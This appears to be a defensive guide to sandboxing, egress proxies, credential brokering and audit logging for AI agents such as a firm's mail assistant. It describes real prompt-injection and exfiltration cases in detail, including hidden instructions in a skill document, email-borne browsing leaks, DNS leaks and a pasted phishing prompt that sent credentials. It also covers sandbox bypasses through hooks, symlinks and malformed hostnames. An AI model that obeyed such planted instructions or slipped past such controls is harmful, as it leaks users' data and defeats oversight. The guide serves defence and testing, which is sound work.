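The start-up times below are from Wang and Zheng's comparison. They measured only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the other figures are a rough guide.

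| Sandbox | Shared with the host | What an escape requires | Start-up | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process limits | Kernel, often readable files | A kernel flaw or a gap in the rules | 6–30 ms | Frequent short commands on a developer's computer |
| Container | Kernel | A flaw in the kernel or runtime | About 300 ms | Reviewed code |
| gVisor | A small part of the kernel's interface | Usually a flaw in gVisor and another in the host | About 200 ms | Untrusted code on rented servers |
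| MicroVM | Hardware, through a monitor | A flaw in the monitor or the virtualisation support | About 100 ms | Hostile code, or code from many customers |

Stronger isolation does not always slow start-up. The gVisor guide attributes most of the start-up time in its own tests to Docker, not to the sandbox. However, *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, reports that microVMs started more slowly than containers and used more memory. DeepSeek uses containers for most software tasks and microVMs for security-sensitive ones.

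For the firm's spreadsheet tool, a half-second delay matters little because the employee is already waiting for the model. Process limits or a plain container would be too weak, because strangers' files will influence the code and many employees' jobs will run on the same server. gVisor is a reasonable choice if the firm rents ordinary virtual servers, but a microVM for each task is better if it owns its hardware.

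### A sandbox for one spreadsheet

The firm might configure the sandbox as follows. The numbers are illustrative, and the firm would adjust them after running some real spreadsheets.

| Item | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| System files and Python libraries | Read-only | The program cannot alter tools that a later task will use |
| The spreadsheet | A read-only copy | The program sees one attachment, not the mailbox |
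| Workspace | One empty folder, at most 100 MB | Only this folder accepts new files |
| Processes and memory | 16 processes, 1 GB | A faulty or hostile program cannot exhaust the server |
| Time | 30 seconds | The host stops every process when the time is up |
| Network | None | The program cannot send the data anywhere |
| Lifetime | A fresh file system for each task | Nothing planted in one task survives into the next |
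| Settings | Stored on the host, outside the sandbox | Neither the employee nor the program can change them |

When the manager asks for the unpaid total, the harness creates the sandbox, copies in the spreadsheet and runs the model's program. The program writes its answer to the workspace. The harness copies out one file of the expected type and size, then deletes everything else. It treats the answer as untrusted text, because the stranger's file may have influenced it.

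The program must also be unable to ignore the limits. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, an opinion piece by the chief executive of the software company Coder, describes a way to check this by scoring each layer of a sandbox from 0 to 4. A setting that a program can bypass at will, such as a variable naming the proxy it should use, scores 1. A limit that the kernel enforces and nobody can reverse while the program runs scores 3.

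Giving each task a fresh file system is simple here because the job takes seconds. Coding agents often keep a workspace for weeks, and it fills with downloaded packages, old source code and stored passwords. NVIDIA recommends deleting such environments regularly, for example by rebuilding a virtual machine every week.

### Settings that employees cannot override

The firm controls its server, but its developers may run coding agents on their laptops, where loosening a limit is often the quickest way to finish a task. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes the sandbox modes in Codex. In read-only mode, the agent can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also change files in the current project and in temporary folders, and network access is off by default. A third mode removes the sandbox.

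Even in workspace-write mode, the project's `.git`, `.codex` and `.agents` folders stay read-only. They can contain settings or scripts that other software later runs outside the sandbox, so an agent that could edit them might escape without attacking the kernel.

An administrator can restrict these choices. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* distinguishes defaults, which users can change during a session, from requirements, which they cannot. A short requirements file might contain:

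```
allowed_sandbox_modes = ["read-only", "workspace-write"]
allow_managed_hooks_only = true

[permissions.filesystem]
deny_read = ["~/.ssh", "/**/*.env"]
```

The first line rules out running without a sandbox. The second allows only hooks supplied by the administrator, where hooks are commands that run automatically at certain points in a session. The last line stops the agent from reading login keys and files that commonly hold passwords.

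*Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes the company's own set-up. OpenAI permits the same two modes and has a second model review requests that cross the sandbox's boundary. It also lets some routine commands run outside the sandbox without approval, such as those that list code changes on GitHub or inspect Kubernetes. These exceptions need care even for read-only commands, because `kubectl get`, which OpenAI permits, can print stored passwords if the developer's account has access to them.

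The managed settings have some gaps that an administrator could easily miss:

- Codex can fetch requirements from OpenAI's servers, but if it has no valid stored copy and the download fails, it starts without them. A requirements file installed on each laptop avoids this, because Codex combines requirements from all sources.
- When Codex runs natively on Windows, the ban on reading certain files covers its own file tools but not the commands it launches.
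- If an employee belongs to two groups with different requirements, Codex applies only the first matching set.

A newer feature handles updates better. According to OpenAI's *Permissions*, once an administrator lists the allowed permission profiles, Codex refuses all others, including any that OpenAI adds in later versions, so an update can't give users a looser option without the administrator's approval.

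If Claude Code's sandbox cannot start, perhaps because a Linux package is missing, Claude Code shows a warning and runs commands without a sandbox. Setting `failIfUnavailable` to true makes it stop instead. When the sandbox blocks a command, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it outside the sandbox, unless the administrator sets `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false. Claude Code also merges lists of writable folders, so a user can add folders to the company's list. The sandbox covers only shell commands and the processes they start, while the agent's own file tools rely on separate permission rules.

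### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, from May 2026, shows how one company chose differently for three groups of users.

In claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on the company's servers, with a file system that lasts only for the session. No code runs on the user's computer, so the main risk is to Anthropic's own systems and to other customers. The drawback is that Claude has no lasting workspace and no access to the user's files.

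Claude Code runs on developers' computers because it has to work with their files and tools. Anthropic first let it read freely but had it ask before writing files, running commands or using the network. The company later restricted the process with Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. The user still decides whether to allow exceptions, which Anthropic considers reasonable because developers can usually tell what a command does.

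Claude Cowork does general office work on the user's desktop, and its typical user cannot judge a shell command. Anthropic therefore put Cowork in a full virtual machine, which can access only the folders the user has selected and Claude's own settings folder. Users can make a folder read-only, writable, or writable without permission to delete, and an administrator can restrict which folders they may share.

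In Cowork's first version, the agent loop, the part of the harness that passes text between the model and its tools, also ran inside the virtual machine, and no program outside could grant an exception. But Cowork stopped working whenever the machine failed to start, so Anthropic moved the loop outside and kept only code execution inside. It also moved local connectors out, partly because some need other programs on the computer. Anthropic says that moving the loop had minimal impact on security, because the machine still limits the code. That seems fair for the code itself, but the loop and the connectors now run on the user's computer, where a flaw in either could do more damage. In July, *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported that researchers had found a way for Cowork to reach files on a Mac, a problem that Anthropic had partially mitigated.

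Anthropic found that standard components such as gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software held, while its own software failed. Docker Sandboxes, a microVM product for coding agents, showed the same pattern. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports that a flaw in the product's credential proxy, fixed on 30 November 2026, could expose passwords, although no program had escaped from the virtual machine. The firm should therefore use an established sandbox and spend most of its testing on the code that connects it to the assistant.

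### What approval prompts achieve

Anthropic's usage data showed that people approved about 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic also found that people paid less attention to each prompt as the number of prompts grew. The approval rate alone does not prove carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless.

Sandboxing reduces the number of approval prompts developers see, because commands that stay inside the sandbox can run without approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports 84% fewer prompts in the company's internal use. This figure doesn't measure how many attacks were prevented, but the remaining prompts are more likely to concern something unusual.

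A model can also review an agent's commands, which saves users many decisions. Claude Code's auto mode catches about 83% of overeager actions, meaning actions that go beyond what the user asked for, and wrongly blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands. If 10 of 10,000 commands were overeager, it would catch about eight, miss about two and block about 40 harmless ones. The 83% figure is for agents that overstep on their own, so the rate could be lower against an attacker trying to deceive the reviewer. Anthropic presents auto mode as an extra layer inside a sandbox, not as a replacement for one.

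In Codex, an action does not run if the reviewing model crashes, gives an unreadable answer or takes too long. This is the safer choice, but Codex takes the opposite approach when a download of its requirements fails.

Companies also have to decide how long an approval lasts. Codex lets a user approve a type of action for the rest of a session. NVIDIA advises against storing approvals at all, because an attacker could later exploit permission that the user gave for a legitimate reason. But asking every time means that users again face too many prompts. A sensible compromise is to move common safe actions inside the sandbox, so that they need no approval, and to ask each time for any exception.

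The prompt to trust a project folder has the same weakness. In Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (2026), Gal Weizman of Forever Security says that everyone clicks "Trust" because the tools are unusable otherwise. Weizman has a stake in the argument, since Anthropic and Microsoft cited that prompt when they declined Forever Security's flaw reports. The argument still seems right, because a developer can rarely inspect a whole project before opening it.

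### How sandboxes fail

A trust prompt cannot protect users from what the software does before they answer. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of such flaws in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a developer downloaded a project to review someone's changes, and the project included a settings file with a hook. Claude Code read the settings while starting up, so the hook ran before the trust prompt appeared. Anthropic fixed the flaws by making Claude Code wait until the user accepts the prompt before reading project settings.

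Such a failure shows up as a process that starts before anyone has approved anything. The firm can test for it with a project whose hook creates an empty marker file. A tester opens the project, leaves the trust prompt unanswered and checks whether the file exists.

Symbolic links, which are file-system entries that point to another location, can cause a less visible failure. Suppose the sandbox allows access to `/work`, and `/work/notes` links to the user's home folder. Software that checks only whether the path begins with `/work` will approve the request, and the operating system will then follow the link out of the workspace. Anthropic therefore advises resolving links before checking the path. The log may show only the permitted path, so the firm should also test this by placing a link in the workspace to a harmless file outside it, then trying to read and change the file through the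 link. The spreadsheet harness needs the same check when it copies out the answer, because a hostile program could leave a link in place of the expected file.

In July 2026, security researchers published a series of sandbox flaws in coding agents. In *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, Miner (2026) summarises the pattern as an agent writing a file that a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran. This is why NVIDIA wants agents to be unable to change configuration files, even with the user's approval.

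Many failures are simpler than these. NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* describes six months of red-team tests on agents ranging from coding tools to always-on assistants. The same four faults kept appearing in the agents the team broke into, though the team does not say how many agents it tested or how often each fault occurred.

The most common weakness was a lack of access control. Some agents held one employee's credentials but answered anyone on the internal network, so a colleague could use those credentials through the agent. The second was tools that let the model run arbitrary code. In some cases, testers only had to ask the agent to write and run a program or install a package. The other two were unrestricted outbound connections and passwords stored where the agent could read them.

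Companies had often tried to prevent such attacks by prompting the model to avoid risky behaviour or by using a second model as a judge. The testers regularly got past both defences, for example by claiming to be administrators or by leading the agent towards a secret in small steps. NVIDIA's first recommendation is to control who can use the agent, and its second is to run commands only in a hardened sandbox. The firm's assistant should therefore check that the person asking owns the mailbox before it starts any sandbox.

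A sandbox can also have the wrong settings from the start. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes tests in which Claude models broke into real outside systems because a configuration error had connected supposedly simulated environments to the internet. The firm should test whether its own sandbox has network access rather than rely on the settings. Before launch and after every change, it can run a small program inside the sandbox that tries to contact a server the firm controls, and investigate if the server receives anything.

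## Controlling outbound connections and credentials

The spreadsheet sandbox has no network access, but few other components can work without it. The firm's harness has to connect to the mail server, the calendar server and the model provider, and a coding agent has to download packages. Rules on these outbound connections are called egress controls.

Anthropic explains that egress controls and file restrictions depend on each other. If a sandbox restricts file access but not network access, hostile code can send out anything it is allowed to read, which could include the keys that log a developer in to other servers. If the sandbox restricts only network access, the code can alter a start-up script or another program that runs outside the sandbox, which can later send the data over its normal network access.

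### One exit, through a proxy

A proxy is a program that makes connections on behalf of other programs. Anthropic's guide to secure deployment describes a design in which a proxy is the only way out:

1. The operator starts the container with no network connection, so any attempt to contact another computer directly fails.
2. The operator links the container to a proxy on the host through a Unix socket, a channel between programs on the same machine.
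3. A program in the container sends the proxy a request that names the host it wants to reach.
4. The proxy compares the name with an allowlist, a short list of permitted destinations, and refuses everything else.
5. The proxy forwards permitted requests and records all of them, including those it refused.

A microVM can use a virtual socket in the same way. On rented cloud servers, the operator can use a private network that has no internet gateway, with a firewall that allows outbound traffic only to the proxy.

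Removing the direct route matters because programs can ignore proxy settings. Most command-line tools read the variable that names the proxy, but the `fetch()` function in Node.js, a common system for running JavaScript, ignores it by default. Such a program fails to connect if the direct route is gone, but otherwise it bypasses the allowlist, even if nobody intended an attack.

Some products allow most outbound connections by default. Docker's documentation describes a default sandbox policy that blocks private networks and cloud metadata services but allows the rest of the internet. This protects the company's internal systems from the agent, but it doesn't stop the agent from sending data to an external website. NVIDIA's red team recommends blocking outbound connections by default. Where companies enforced tight egress controls, the testers had to do everything through the agent, which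 slowed them down and made their attacks less reliable.

OpenAI's policy for Codex allows expected domains, requires approval for unfamiliar ones, and blocks Pastebin, a site where anyone can post text. The firm's mail assistant runs with nobody watching to give approval, so its proxy should refuse unfamiliar domains. Even a single refusal in the proxy's records is worth investigating, because a session that summarises one message has no reason to contact an unknown host.

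### Name lookups, redirects and services that fetch addresses

The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as `example.com` into a network address. A lookup passes through a chain of servers to the one responsible for the domain, which an attacker can run for a domain they own. A component that can look up any name can therefore leak data by including it in the name, without opening a connection to the attacker.

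Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a leak from ChatGPT's code-execution environment, which blocked direct connections but still looked up domain names. The researchers built a customised ChatGPT that acted as a personal doctor and gave it a patient's test results. The patient's name and the medical assessment reached the researchers' server through these lookups. When the user asked whether the data had been sent anywhere, ChatGPT said it had not. OpenAI had already found the underlying problem itself and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

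Amazon's cloud division, AWS, had the same gap in a service that runs code for agents. *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter’s ‘Sandbox’ mode allows DNS queries* (2026), by the security company BeyondTrust, reports that DNS lookups from this mode still reached the public internet, although AWS had advertised it as complete isolation. The code ran in Firecracker microVMs, but these did not prevent the problem because AWS had left lookups on so that code could reach its storage service. BeyondTrust told AWS about the gap in September 2025. AWS deployed a fix in November, withdrew it, and decided in December to change the documentation instead. It closed the gap in April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust disclosed it publicly.

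When a proxy is the only way out of the sandbox, programs inside don't need to look up hostnames. They pass each hostname to the proxy, which should check it against the allowlist before looking it up.

Redirects are another way around an allowlist. A web server can answer a request by sending the requesting software to a different address. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) points out that a link that starts on a trusted site can therefore end on an attacker's. If a program inside the sandbox follows the redirect, the proxy checks the second request too. A page-fetching tool that runs outside the sandbox may check only the first address, so the firm should send that tool's traffic through the proxy as well.

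A permitted service may also fetch any address it receives, as Bing did in SearchLeak, and that second request does not pass through the firm's proxy. The firm can leave such a service off the allowlist or block the function that fetches addresses.

To block a function, the proxy has to read the request. Most web traffic uses TLS encryption, so an ordinary proxy can read the host's name but not the page, account or content. Claude Code's built-in proxy works this way, and Anthropic warns that the proxy relies on the name the program supplies. In domain fronting, a program gives the proxy a permitted name and then requests a different site inside the encrypted connection. A TLS-terminating proxy prevents this by decrypting each request, checking it and encrypting it again. Software in the sandbox must trust the proxy's certificate, and the proxy itself becomes a sensitive system because it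 handles the decrypted traffic.

### The Cowork upload case

In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Claude Cowork as a research preview, the security company PromptArmor showed that files could leave through a permitted destination. Cowork's virtual machine blocked almost all outside hosts but had to allow `api.anthropic.com`, the address through which programs use Anthropic's models. PromptArmor's *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files* describes the attack:

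1. The user gave Cowork access to a folder of confidential property files.
2. The user uploaded a Word document of the kind people share on online forums. It looked like a "skill", a reusable set of instructions for Claude. White, one-point text in the document contained further instructions and an API key, a code that identifies an Anthropic account. The key belonged to the attacker.
3. The user asked Cowork to analyse the files with the skill.
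4. Claude followed the hidden instructions and ran a command that uploaded the largest available file to Anthropic's file storage service with the attacker's key.
5. The proxy recognised a permitted host and forwarded the upload. The file arrived in the attacker's account, where the attacker could ask Claude about its contents.

Cowork never asked the user for approval. The stolen loan estimate contained financial figures and partial social security numbers. PromptArmor used Claude Haiku for this demonstration, but the more resistant Opus 4.5 also uploaded customer records in a separate test. According to PromptArmor, the researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the weakness in claude.ai, and Anthropic had acknowledged it without fixing it. Anthropic had advised Cowork's users to watch for suspicious actions. PromptArmor, like Willison, considered this advice unfair to people who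 don't program.

Anthropic now describes an allowlist entry as a grant of capability, because allowing a domain allows every function that a program can reach there. It had previously thought of the allowlist as a filter on destinations, but allowing `api.anthropic.com` meant allowing uploads to any Anthropic account. A broad entry such as `github.com` has the same problem, since an attacker can receive data through the same site that developers download code from. The entry in OpenAI's published Codex policy that allows all of OpenAI's own domains deserves the same scrutiny.

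Anthropic fixed the flaw by using a proxy inside the virtual machine to intercept traffic to the Anthropic API. The proxy forwards only requests that carry the session token issued to that machine, so an upload with the attacker's key fails. It also blocks the headers that would make Anthropic's servers fetch content from an outside address.

Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers cannot distinguish a Cowork request from any other customer's. However, hostile code that took full control of the machine could presumably interfere with the proxy. The mail firm can avoid this weakness by running its proxy outside the sandbox, because its harness issues the tokens and can give the proxy the token for each session.

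### When the employee issues the instruction

The Cowork attack used text the user could not see. In an internal exercise in February 2026, an Anthropic researcher instead tricked an employee into giving Claude Code the hostile instruction. The researcher sent an email that looked like an ordinary request for help, with a prompt ready to paste. Alongside routine set-up steps, the prompt contained an instruction to read the file holding the employee's AWS credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 runs.

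The 24 successes measure how reliably this one prompt worked, not how often employees fall for such emails. Anthropic's model-level defences did not help because they look for actions that depart from what the user wants. If a web page contains an instruction to send a password file to a stranger, the action conflicts with the user's request, and a classifier can look for that conflict. In this attack the employee had supplied the instruction, so sending the file was part of the request. Anthropic observes that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same. ToolFence failed in a similar way when the user's own request presented an attacker's account as the new landlord's.

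Regardless of intent, a file rule could have stopped the agent from reading the credentials, and an egress rule could have blocked connections to the unknown address.

Staff later shared the working prompt in Anthropic's internal Slack, where some agents read messages. The staff added a marker phrase to the thread to detect whether an agent picked up the prompt.

### Keeping credentials out of the sandbox

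NVIDIA's testers found passwords and access tokens in environment variables, command histories, settings files and code repositories. Controls on outbound connections stopped the testers from sending these secrets over the network, but the testers could often get the agent to print them in the chat instead. A company therefore has to keep secrets away from the agent as well as control the agent's connections.

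The usual way to keep credentials out of the sandbox is credential brokering, in which the agent sends a request without a working credential and a proxy outside the sandbox adds the real one. In Docker's version, the agent sees only a placeholder, which the proxy on the host replaces. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) announced a similar feature in April, with outbound rules that can differ for each sandbox. Some keys have to stay inside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that the agent's code can read the key that connects the sandbox to OpenAI's service, and OpenAI limits that key to making the connection.

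Brokering prevents theft of a credential but not its misuse. An agent influenced by an attacker can still make any request to which the proxy will attach the key, so the proxy could become another confused deputy. The credential therefore needs to be narrow. For each task, the firm can issue a token that covers one employee, one service and one kind of action, and expires within minutes. NVIDIA recommends revoking such a token as soon as the task is complete. Cowork's virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which can end without affecting the user's own login.

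Default permissions can be far broader than this. BeyondTrust found that a default role in AWS's starter kit let the code service read every storage bucket in the customer's account and gave it full access to every secret in the account's secrets manager.

The system that holds the data should check authorisation again, because the harness or the proxy may have approved the request by mistake. For example, a mail server should check whether a token may read a given mailbox. ChatGPT's connected apps follow this principle. According to OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, enabling an app does not override the permissions in the system it connects to.

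For the mail assistant, the whole policy fits in three rows:

| Destination | Requests the proxy permits | Credential the proxy adds | Check at the destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Requests for answers, no file uploads | The firm's own key, limited to this function | The key covers the function |
| Mail server | Reading the selected message, or searching the mailbox if the employee asked for it | A short-lived, read-only token for one mailbox | The token matches the mailbox and has not expired |
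| Calendar server | Creating an entry after the employee confirms it | A short-lived token for one calendar | The entry is private and has no guests |

### When the provider runs the agent

If the provider runs the agent, the agent's web requests leave from the provider's data centre and bypass the company's proxy, endpoint software and browser rules.

Radware's *ShadowLeak* showed how an attacker could steal Gmail data through Deep Research, a ChatGPT feature that gathers material for reports. The test user had connected the feature to Gmail, and one email in the inbox contained instructions to find an employee's name and address in other messages and open a URL containing them. When the user requested research on the day's email, the agent opened the URL with its own browsing tool, which sent the details to Radware's server. The user's screen showed no sign of the leak.

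EchoLeak needed the victim's browser to load an image, so browser controls might have stopped it. ChatGPT also displayed images only from certain sites, but Radware, a security company, found no comparable limit on the agent's browsing tool. The agent refused Radware's first, more direct instructions. The final email described the attacker's server as a compliance system and encoding the data as a security measure, and it worked in every repeated test. Radware reported the flaw in June 2025, OpenAI fixed it by early August, and Radware announced it in September.

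OpenAI also stopped ChatGPT from modifying addresses before opening them. Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes a way around this restriction. The attacker supplied many complete addresses, and the agent leaked data by choosing which ones to open. Radware reported the flaw in September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

In January 2026, OpenAI described a stricter check. The agent opens an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to users' conversations, has already recorded that exact address. Otherwise, the agent has to find another source or the user sees a warning. An address that was already public is unlikely to contain a user's secret. The choice between public addresses might still reveal something, and OpenAI promises only to prevent quiet leaks through the address itself. OpenAI explains in a separate post that the check, called Safe Url, also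 applies to searches and page visits in Deep Research.

Companies that want a firmer limit can use Lockdown Mode, which OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced in February for business and institutional plans. In this mode, ChatGPT browses only stored copies of web pages, so browsing sends no live requests outside OpenAI's network. Lockdown Mode also turns off Deep Research and agent mode.

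Lockdown Mode still leaves some ways for data to get out. It doesn't affect Codex's network access, and in managed workspaces it doesn't automatically disable connected apps. Administrators have to choose which apps and actions to allow, and OpenAI advises against any write action whose result an attacker might see. The calendar entry in the Gemini attack was such a result. OpenAI says that Lockdown Mode cannot guarantee against data leaks, and that a planted instruction can still make an answer wrong.

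A company should also find out where each connector's traffic starts. On OpenAI's agent platform, some connectors run in the customer's environment, where the customer's proxy can restrict them, while remote ones connect from OpenAI's service. To restrict those, the company has to rely on the provider's rules and on permissions in the connected system.

### Testing an egress policy

Egress proxies can fail too. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* reports two flaws in Claude Code's network sandbox. In the first, which Anthropic fixed in November 2025, a setting meant to block all outbound traffic allowed all of it. In the second, the proxy approved a malformed hostname because it ended in a permitted domain, but the operating system read only the first part of the name and connected to the attacker's host. That flaw was present from October 2025 until the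 end of March 2026. Aonan Guan, who reported it, complained that Anthropic had not warned users about either flaw.

The firm should run the following tests with harmless data before launch and after every update. It needs a web server and a domain whose DNS lookups it can observe. An error message inside the sandbox isn't enough evidence that a connection was blocked, because BeyondTrust's test command appeared to fail even though its lookup had reached the outside server.

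| Test | Result the firm should see |
|---|---|
| Connect directly to the test server, ignoring the proxy settings | The server receives nothing |
| Look up an invented name under the test domain | The domain's name server receives no query |
| Request an unlisted host through the proxy | The proxy refuses and records the session, host and time |
| Empty the allowlist, then stop the proxy | Every connection fails in both cases |
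| Request malformed names and names that merely resemble permitted ones | The proxy refuses them all |
| Follow a redirect from a permitted site to the test server, using every tool that fetches pages | The server receives nothing |
| Give each permitted service the test server's address to fetch | The server receives nothing |
| Upload a file to a permitted service with a second account's key | The proxy refuses, and the second account stays empty |
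| Search the sandbox for credentials, then ask the assistant for them in the chat | Only placeholders or narrowly limited keys appear |
| Use a token after its task has ended, or on another employee's mailbox | The mail server refuses |
| Send a provider-run assistant an email with an instruction to open a test address containing an invented phrase | The phrase never reaches the server |

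## Logging what the summariser did

The egress proxy records every connection the assistant makes, but not which email the model had read or what the employee had asked for. If the sales manager finds a meeting in her calendar that nobody arranged, the security team has to answer seven questions to reconstruct the whole session.

| Question | What goes wrong without the answer |
|---|---|
| Who asked? | The team cannot tell the manager's request from one by somebody using her account |
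| Which content did the model read? | The team may examine the email as Outlook displays it and miss hidden text |
| Which software version and instructions ran? | The team cannot tell which other summaries have the same fault |
| What did the model return? | Running the model again may produce a different summary |
| Which tools did it call, and with what arguments? | An attacker's argument in a permitted tool looks like normal use |
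| Which policy allowed or refused each call? | The team cannot tell whether a rule failed or never applied |
| What changed? | The team cannot repair the damage or judge how serious it was |

OpenAI recommends combining three sources. The gateway that controls access can show what the agent attempted and with what authority. Endpoint software can show the state of the machine at the time, and the harness can often show the purpose of the action. For the mail assistant, the harness is the best place to start, because the request, the email, the instructions and the tool calls all pass through it.

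### One record from the mail assistant

Suppose the manager selects a supplier's email and types "summarise this, put the meeting in my calendar and invite everyone it mentions". The calendar policy refuses the guest, because the address came from the email. The harness then offers an entry without guests, and the manager confirms it. The harness might write the following record, in which the identifiers are invented and the hashes shortened:

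```
time: 2026-12-03T09:14:22Z
trace_id: 9c1e5a7d2b604f38a1d7e3c05f82b496
schema: mail-log-4
who:
  employee: u-2071
  sign_in: si-90c4
  task_token: tt-5518
  request: vault/48213/request
read:
  message_id: a81f@supplier.example
  input: vault/48213/input
  input_sha256: 5d0c...e7a1
ran:
  harness: 3.8.1
  instructions: [planner-14, reader-22]
  policy: calendar-9
  gen_ai.provider.name: example-provider
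  gen_ai.request.model: example-model
  gen_ai.response.model: example-model-2026-10
returned:
  summary: vault/48213/summary
  summary_sha256: 91be...04c7
tools:
  - {id: call-1, name: read_email, message: a81f@supplier.example,
     decision: allowed, rule: selected-message}
  - {id: call-2, name: create_event, start: 2026-12-10T14:00Z,
     end: 2026-12-10T15:00Z, guests: [k.lund@supplier.example],
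     decision: refused, rule: no-outside-guests}
  - {id: call-3, name: create_event, start: 2026-12-10T14:00Z,
     end: 2026-12-10T15:00Z, guests: [], decision: allowed,
     rule: private-entry, confirmed_by: u-2071}
changed:
  calendar_entry: ev-66120
network:
  proxy_requests: [px-3301, px-3302, px-3303, px-3304, px-3305]
```

Three kinds of identifier link this record to other logs. The message ID links to the mail log, where an investigator can find every other employee who received the same email. The sign-in and task-token IDs link to the identity log, which shows the device the manager used and the access the assistant had for this task. The proxy IDs link to the network log.

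In this session, the assistant made five connections: one to fetch the email, three to the model (one for the planner and two for the reader), and one to create the calendar entry. The refused call produced no connection, so the investigator can confirm from a separate system that no invitation went out.

Entries that begin with `vault` point to text in a separate store. The stored input has to be the exact text the model received after cleaning, because the original email may look different on screen, as it did in Gibney's test. The hash is a short fingerprint of the text that lets the investigator check whether the stored copy has changed since the harness wrote the record.

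The firm may request a model by a general name, which the provider then maps to a particular version, so the record includes both. If a new version obeys planted instructions more often, the team can find every summary that version produced.

### The OpenTelemetry conventions

The field names in the record that begin with `gen_ai` come from OpenTelemetry's semantic conventions, which are lists of agreed field names. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common formats for telemetry so that a company can search logs from different suppliers together. In OpenTelemetry, a span describes one operation, such as a call to a model, and a trace joins the spans that belong to one request.

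OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* would divide the example record into one span for each model call and one for each tool call, all with the same trace ID. Every model-call span must include the operation and the provider, and should include the requested model and the conversation ID if they are available. The model version used and the number of tokens are recommended fields. A tool-call span should include the tool's name and a call ID.

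These spans record prompts, answers, tool arguments and tool results only if a developer opts in. The default log therefore lacks the information needed to answer most of the seven questions. The spans also have no standard field for the policy that allowed a call or for the resulting change, so the firm has to add its own.

The conventions are not yet stable. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, still with the status "Development", and had made no official release by 21 August. In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described an experiment in which AI agents write the code that emits these fields, a checking tool tests the output, and engineers review the work.

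The main practical risk is that a field's name changes. Greptime (2026) reports that `gen_ai.provider.name` replaced `gen_ai.system` in version 1.37. OpenTelemetry advises that existing software keep emitting the old names until the operator opts in to the new ones, so two applications in one company may use different names. A search for the new name would then miss records from the application still using the old one, without any error message.

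Fngi (2026), in *Day 29｜展望：OpenTelemetry GenAI 語意慣例的下一步與生態系演進*, recommends treating field names as a versioned contract, converting them to one form before export, and regularly checking that dashboards still cover all the data. The `schema` field in the firm's record helps with this by identifying which set of names is in use.

Tracing systems often keep only a sample of traces to save space, which is reasonable for measuring speed but not for investigating attacks. If the firm kept one trace in a hundred, a single successful attack would have a 99% chance of leaving no record. The firm should therefore keep a record of every session.

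### What Codex exports

The firm writes its own harness for the mail assistant, but its developers use coding agents whose harnesses come from a supplier. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* lists the events that Codex can export through OpenTelemetry, under OpenAI's own names. The most useful for an investigation are:

| Event | What it contains |
|---|---|
| `codex.conversation_starts` | The model and the sandbox and approval settings |
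| `codex.user_prompt` | The prompt's length, and its text only if someone has enabled that |
| `codex.api_request` | The success, duration and errors of a request to the model |
| `codex.tool_decision` | Whether a tool call went ahead, and whether the user or the configuration decided |
| `codex.tool_result` | The call's duration and success, and a snippet of its output |

Codex can also export its network proxy's decisions to allow or block connections. OpenAI says ordinary security logs mostly show what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, while Codex events help explain why. Suppose a developer's laptop sends a credentials file to an unknown address. Endpoint software may record the process and the connection, but only the prompt would show that the developer had pasted in a stranger's instructions, as in Anthropic's phishing exercise.

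Codex exports no log events by default, and when a company turns the export on, Codex still removes the text of prompts unless prompt logging is also switched on. OpenAI's published configuration for its own staff switches it on. Even with prompt logging off, the log could contain sensitive data, because the snippet of a tool's output could include a password. Codex sends events in batches and sends any that remain when it shuts down, so a crash might lose the last few events.

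Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes a similar export from Claude Code, which likewise starts only after someone enables it.

### Full text or metadata

David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, "potentially including full input and output" of the model, along with its tool use. OpenAI recommends minimising or redacting sensitive content and keeping the references and decisions that a reviewer needs. The example record follows OpenAI's advice and takes up about 1 KB. With the request, the email and the summary included, it might take up 8 KB. At 50,000 summaries a day, the two choices need the following storage, before compression, search indexes and backups:

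| Period | Full text, 8 KB each | Metadata, 1 KB each |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 400 MB | 50 MB |
| 30 days | 12 GB | 1.5 GB |
| One year | 146 GB | 18.25 GB |

A year of full text would fit on an ordinary laptop, so storage should not decide whether this firm logs it. The logs could grow faster if employees often ask questions about their whole mailbox, since an answer based on 20 messages of 6 KB each would add 120 KB to its record. If the SIEM charges by volume, the extra text would also matter more for the bill than for disk space.

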